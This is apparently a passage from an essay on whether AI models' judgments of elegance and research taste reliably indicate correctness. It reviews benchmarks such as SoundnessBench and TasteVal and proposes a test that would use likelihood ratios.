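Zhong and colleagues' study suggests that how well a proposal is presented is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature published by the end of 2025, and compared them with papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. The comparison may be unfair to the models, since people tend to publish the projects that worked out. Even so, someone judging the proposals by their presentation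 would have missed their greatest weakness.

### Telling sound plans from unsound ones

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked models whether planned experiments could properly test a hypothesis, which is closer to a question about correctness. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and removed the results, leaving only the plans. They kept 1,099 plans on which reviewers had largely agreed, 641 with high scores for soundness and 458 with low ones. Twelve models judged each plan, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong.

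| Prompt | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an approved plan is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 | 63% |
| Strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 | 72% |

These are averages over the models. Since 58% of the plans were sound, approval under the ordinary prompt added very little evidence that a plan was sound. The strict prompt made approval more informative, but the models then rejected almost two-thirds of the sound plans. GPT-5.4 had a likelihood ratio of 2.1 with the ordinary prompt, one of the best results, but it approved none of the sound plans with the strict prompt. For a model this sensitive to wording, the likelihood ratio changes with the prompt.

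The conference's reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have marked some plans down for faults that appeared only in the results. To allow for this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these experts considered unsound.

The target here is expert opinion about soundness, which is closer to truth than a general preference but can still be wrong. The models were asked directly about soundness. If they struggle with that, there is little reason to expect their ratings of elegance to be a better guide to soundness, since rating elegance doesn't require them to look for flaws. Newer models may have improved, as they have at grading proofs.

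### Learning from citations and journals

Expert judgments are expensive to collect, so some researchers train models on existing records, such as citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and rewarded models for predicting from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, after the training period, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The skill also transferred to fields that weren't in the training data.

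The model was trained to predict popularity. In one example, it correctly predicted that a paper about a training algorithm would get more citations than one about generating training data, partly because algorithms stay useful for longer. That reasoning is sensible for predicting citations but has nothing to do with whether the algorithm works. *TastyBench*, an early research update, likewise used the rate at which papers gain citations, and its creators suspect this is a flawed measure of taste.

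A model could predict citations well and still tell us little about correctness. Suppose that when one paper is correct and another is wrong, the correct one gets more citations 55% of the time. A model that predicts citations with 83% accuracy, whichever paper is correct, would pick the correct paper 53% of the time:

**0.55 × 0.83 + 0.45 × 0.17 = 0.53**

That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Training the model to predict citations perfectly would raise it only to 1.2, because citations are only loosely related to truth.

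Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for another reason. Citations build up over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and reviewers can't use any of this to judge an untested idea. Gong and colleagues instead trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a study, showing them only the research question and the theory behind it.

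In management research, the best trained model chose the right tier 59.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and an average of 31.1% for 11 leading models without this training. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members, voting in groups of about three, chose correctly 41.6% of the time. In the other seven social sciences, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The trained models were also more confident when they were right, which would help an editor decide which predictions to rely on.

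This target is journals' past preferences, and Gong and colleagues say that a journal's tier is not the same as quality. Because they removed the methods and results, the models couldn't have judged whether a study's conclusions were true. The model beat the editors at predicting where a study had appeared, but that doesn't mean it was better at recognising good research. If journals favour neat theories that later fail to replicate, a model trained on their decisions will learn to favour such theories too.

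### When experiments decide

Models look much better when experiments settle the matter. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or adapting a model to a new task. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. It had 40 hours on one high-end processor for each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same work with the same agent and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem:

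**compute multiplier = hours of computing the expert needed ÷ hours the model needed to reach the same score**

If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost roughly a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

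Jaffe and Sherburn test for experimental success, so a persuasive description of an experiment gets no credit if the resulting system does badly on a hidden test. But they deliberately used problems that were easy to score and gave quick feedback. A model could start with a poor idea, see it fail within hours and try something else, whereas someone choosing a year-long study needs the first idea to be good.

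TasteVal also gave the models their problems, so it didn't test whether they could choose worthwhile ones. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Models may have good taste where there is feedback and poor taste elsewhere, as the results of TasteVal and TASTE suggest, but the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this. TASTE scored models against researchers' preferences, so a model could have picked the proposals that would have worked and still scored badly. Carrying out both proposals in each pair would show how often that happened.

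### A test that would answer the question

None of these studies compared models' judgments with the truth or asked models about elegance. A direct test would use correct and incorrect arguments, with elegant and inelegant examples of each. Experts would classify the arguments by elegance, and models would then rate them without being told which were correct.

The student's polynomial from the first section can supply all four combinations of elegance and correctness. The correct factoring is elegant, and so is the incorrect one with the square on the wrong bracket. The calculus proof is correct but less elegant. It becomes wrong if the student puts the turning points at 1/3 and −1 instead of −1/3 and 1, although it still reaches the true conclusion that the lowest value is 0. Using several proofs of one statement keeps the problem's difficulty constant.

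A test set with equal numbers of each kind of argument makes it easier to find out what affects a model's ratings, but it can't give the likelihood ratio a reader needs. Suppose a model rates 80% of elegant arguments and 20% of inelegant ones as elegant, whether or not they are correct. The table shows the results for a balanced set of 400 arguments and for the invented collection of 1,000 proofs from the first section.

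| Kind of argument | Called elegant by the model | Balanced set | Original collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant, correct | 80% | 100 | 300 |
| Elegant, wrong | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| Inelegant, correct | 20% | 100 | 300 |
| Inelegant, wrong | 20% | 100 | 300 |
| Likelihood ratio | | 1 | 1.4 |

The ratio in the balanced set is 1 because the researchers made elegance equally common among correct and wrong arguments. In the original collection, elegance is more common among the correct ones, so the same ratings are evidence of correctness. A test therefore needs both a balanced set and an unselected set of arguments that people or models actually produced. A ratio above 1 in the balanced set would mean that the model's ratings reflect something besides elegance, perhaps errors the model noticed.

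Matching the arguments for length creates a similar problem. It helps because length can mislead a judge, but it could also remove a real reason why elegance is evidence. Elegance partly means using few steps, and a shorter proof may have fewer places for an error. Researchers should therefore report the ratio with and without length matching.

The models would also have to rate elegance without first checking validity. Researchers could tell them to assume every step is valid, and ask about correctness in a separate conversation. A model that reasons at length might check anyway. Researchers could detect this with pairs of proofs that differ by one small error, since a model that checked would rate the faulty version as less elegant. Rewriting all the arguments in one plain style would remove most differences in polish, but someone would have to check that the rewriting hadn't repaired any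 errors.

Formal verification could settle which proofs are correct, provided that the Lean version follows the written proof step by step. For research plans, someone would have to carry out the studies, including those the models rated inelegant, because a laboratory that funds only the elegant plans will never learn how often the others would have succeeded. For arguments about the future, researchers would have to record the ratings now and wait for the outcomes. They could use old arguments with known outcomes only if the model's training data ended before those outcomes, since otherwise its ratings might reflect knowledge of who was right.

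The test would need many arguments in every field. Suppose a model rates half of the correct arguments and a quarter of the wrong ones as elegant, so the ratio of the two rates is 2. With 50 correct and 50 wrong arguments, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 3.5. With 500 of each, it runs from about 1.7 to 2.4.

Researchers would then recalculate the ratio using only the arguments that had passed a direct check by a referee or an AI grader. This would show whether elegance provides evidence beyond the check. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the flawed proofs in Gonzalez and colleagues' study, so a similar grader would leave about 190 of 500 wrong proofs to study. Finally, they would train a model to satisfy the judge of elegance and repeat the test on that model's arguments, because such training can make the original ratio no longer apply.

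Several studies have done parts of this. Petrov and colleagues had a model compare the simplicity of correct and incorrect solutions, but published only aggregate ratings for each model that wrote the solutions. Gonzalez and colleagues and Ma and colleagues collected AI-written proofs marked by experts. Liang and colleagues measured how training changed the value of a model's claims as evidence, though the claims were about products. Ho and colleagues planted known flaws in research plans, which is a good way to create wrong versions without relying on anyone's opinion. Adding elegance ratings to one of the sets of marked proofs would probably take the least work to start.

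### Carrying the result into fields without checks

Suppose the test found a ratio of 2 for proofs. The best reason to apply that figure to a conceptual argument that nobody can verify is that the same model would judge both. If the model responds to general virtues, such as having no unnecessary premises, its judgment might be informative in both cases. Tong and colleagues also show that a judgment learned in some fields can work in others, although their target was popularity in every field.

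The evidence so far is mostly against assuming that a ratio will carry over from one field to another. In competition mathematics, simplicity may be a sign of error, while Dalal and colleagues found that simpler explanations of everyday events were more often right. If the relationship between simplicity and correctness can reverse between two fields where answers are known, nobody can safely assume its direction in a third. In McGuinness and colleagues' experiment, people's feelings of insight were likewise a much better guide on word puzzles than on an open-ended creative task.

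Researchers can test this by treating a checkable field as if it were uncheckable. They could measure the ratio in algebra, geometry, programming and short machine-learning experiments, use the results to predict the ratio in chemistry, and then check the prediction. If the ratio stayed between 1.8 and 2.2 in ten varied fields, they could reasonably expect a similar ratio in an eleventh. If it ranged from 0.7 to 3, the average would be nearly useless for predicting the ratio in a new field.

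Even consistent results would not settle the question, because fields where correctness cannot be checked may differ from the rest in ways that matter. People and models in checkable fields find out when an attractive idea is wrong and can adjust their taste. Without such checks, an attractive error can survive for decades, and models learn from the texts that repeat it. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training does little to protect models from errors that follow a consistent pattern.

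Carrying over the ratio is most reasonable when little else changes. A ratio for formalised proofs in algebra should be a fair guide to similar unformalised proofs, if the same model judges them and the same kinds of author wrote them. It would be much less reliable for a forecast about AI, which depends on facts about the world as well as reasoning.

In that case, the ratio may carry over for only part of the argument. Suppose an argument has a 60% chance of being valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, and an independent 50% chance that all its premises are true. The chance of both is 30%. If a judgment of elegance with a ratio of 2 applies to the reasoning but not to the premises, the chance that the argument is valid rises to 75%, but the overall chance rises only to 37.5%. The overall chance cannot exceed 50%, however elegant the reasoning, because the premises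 have only a 50% chance of being true.

A reader would also need to know the base rate, the share of arguments in the field that are correct, which is unknown if nobody can check them.
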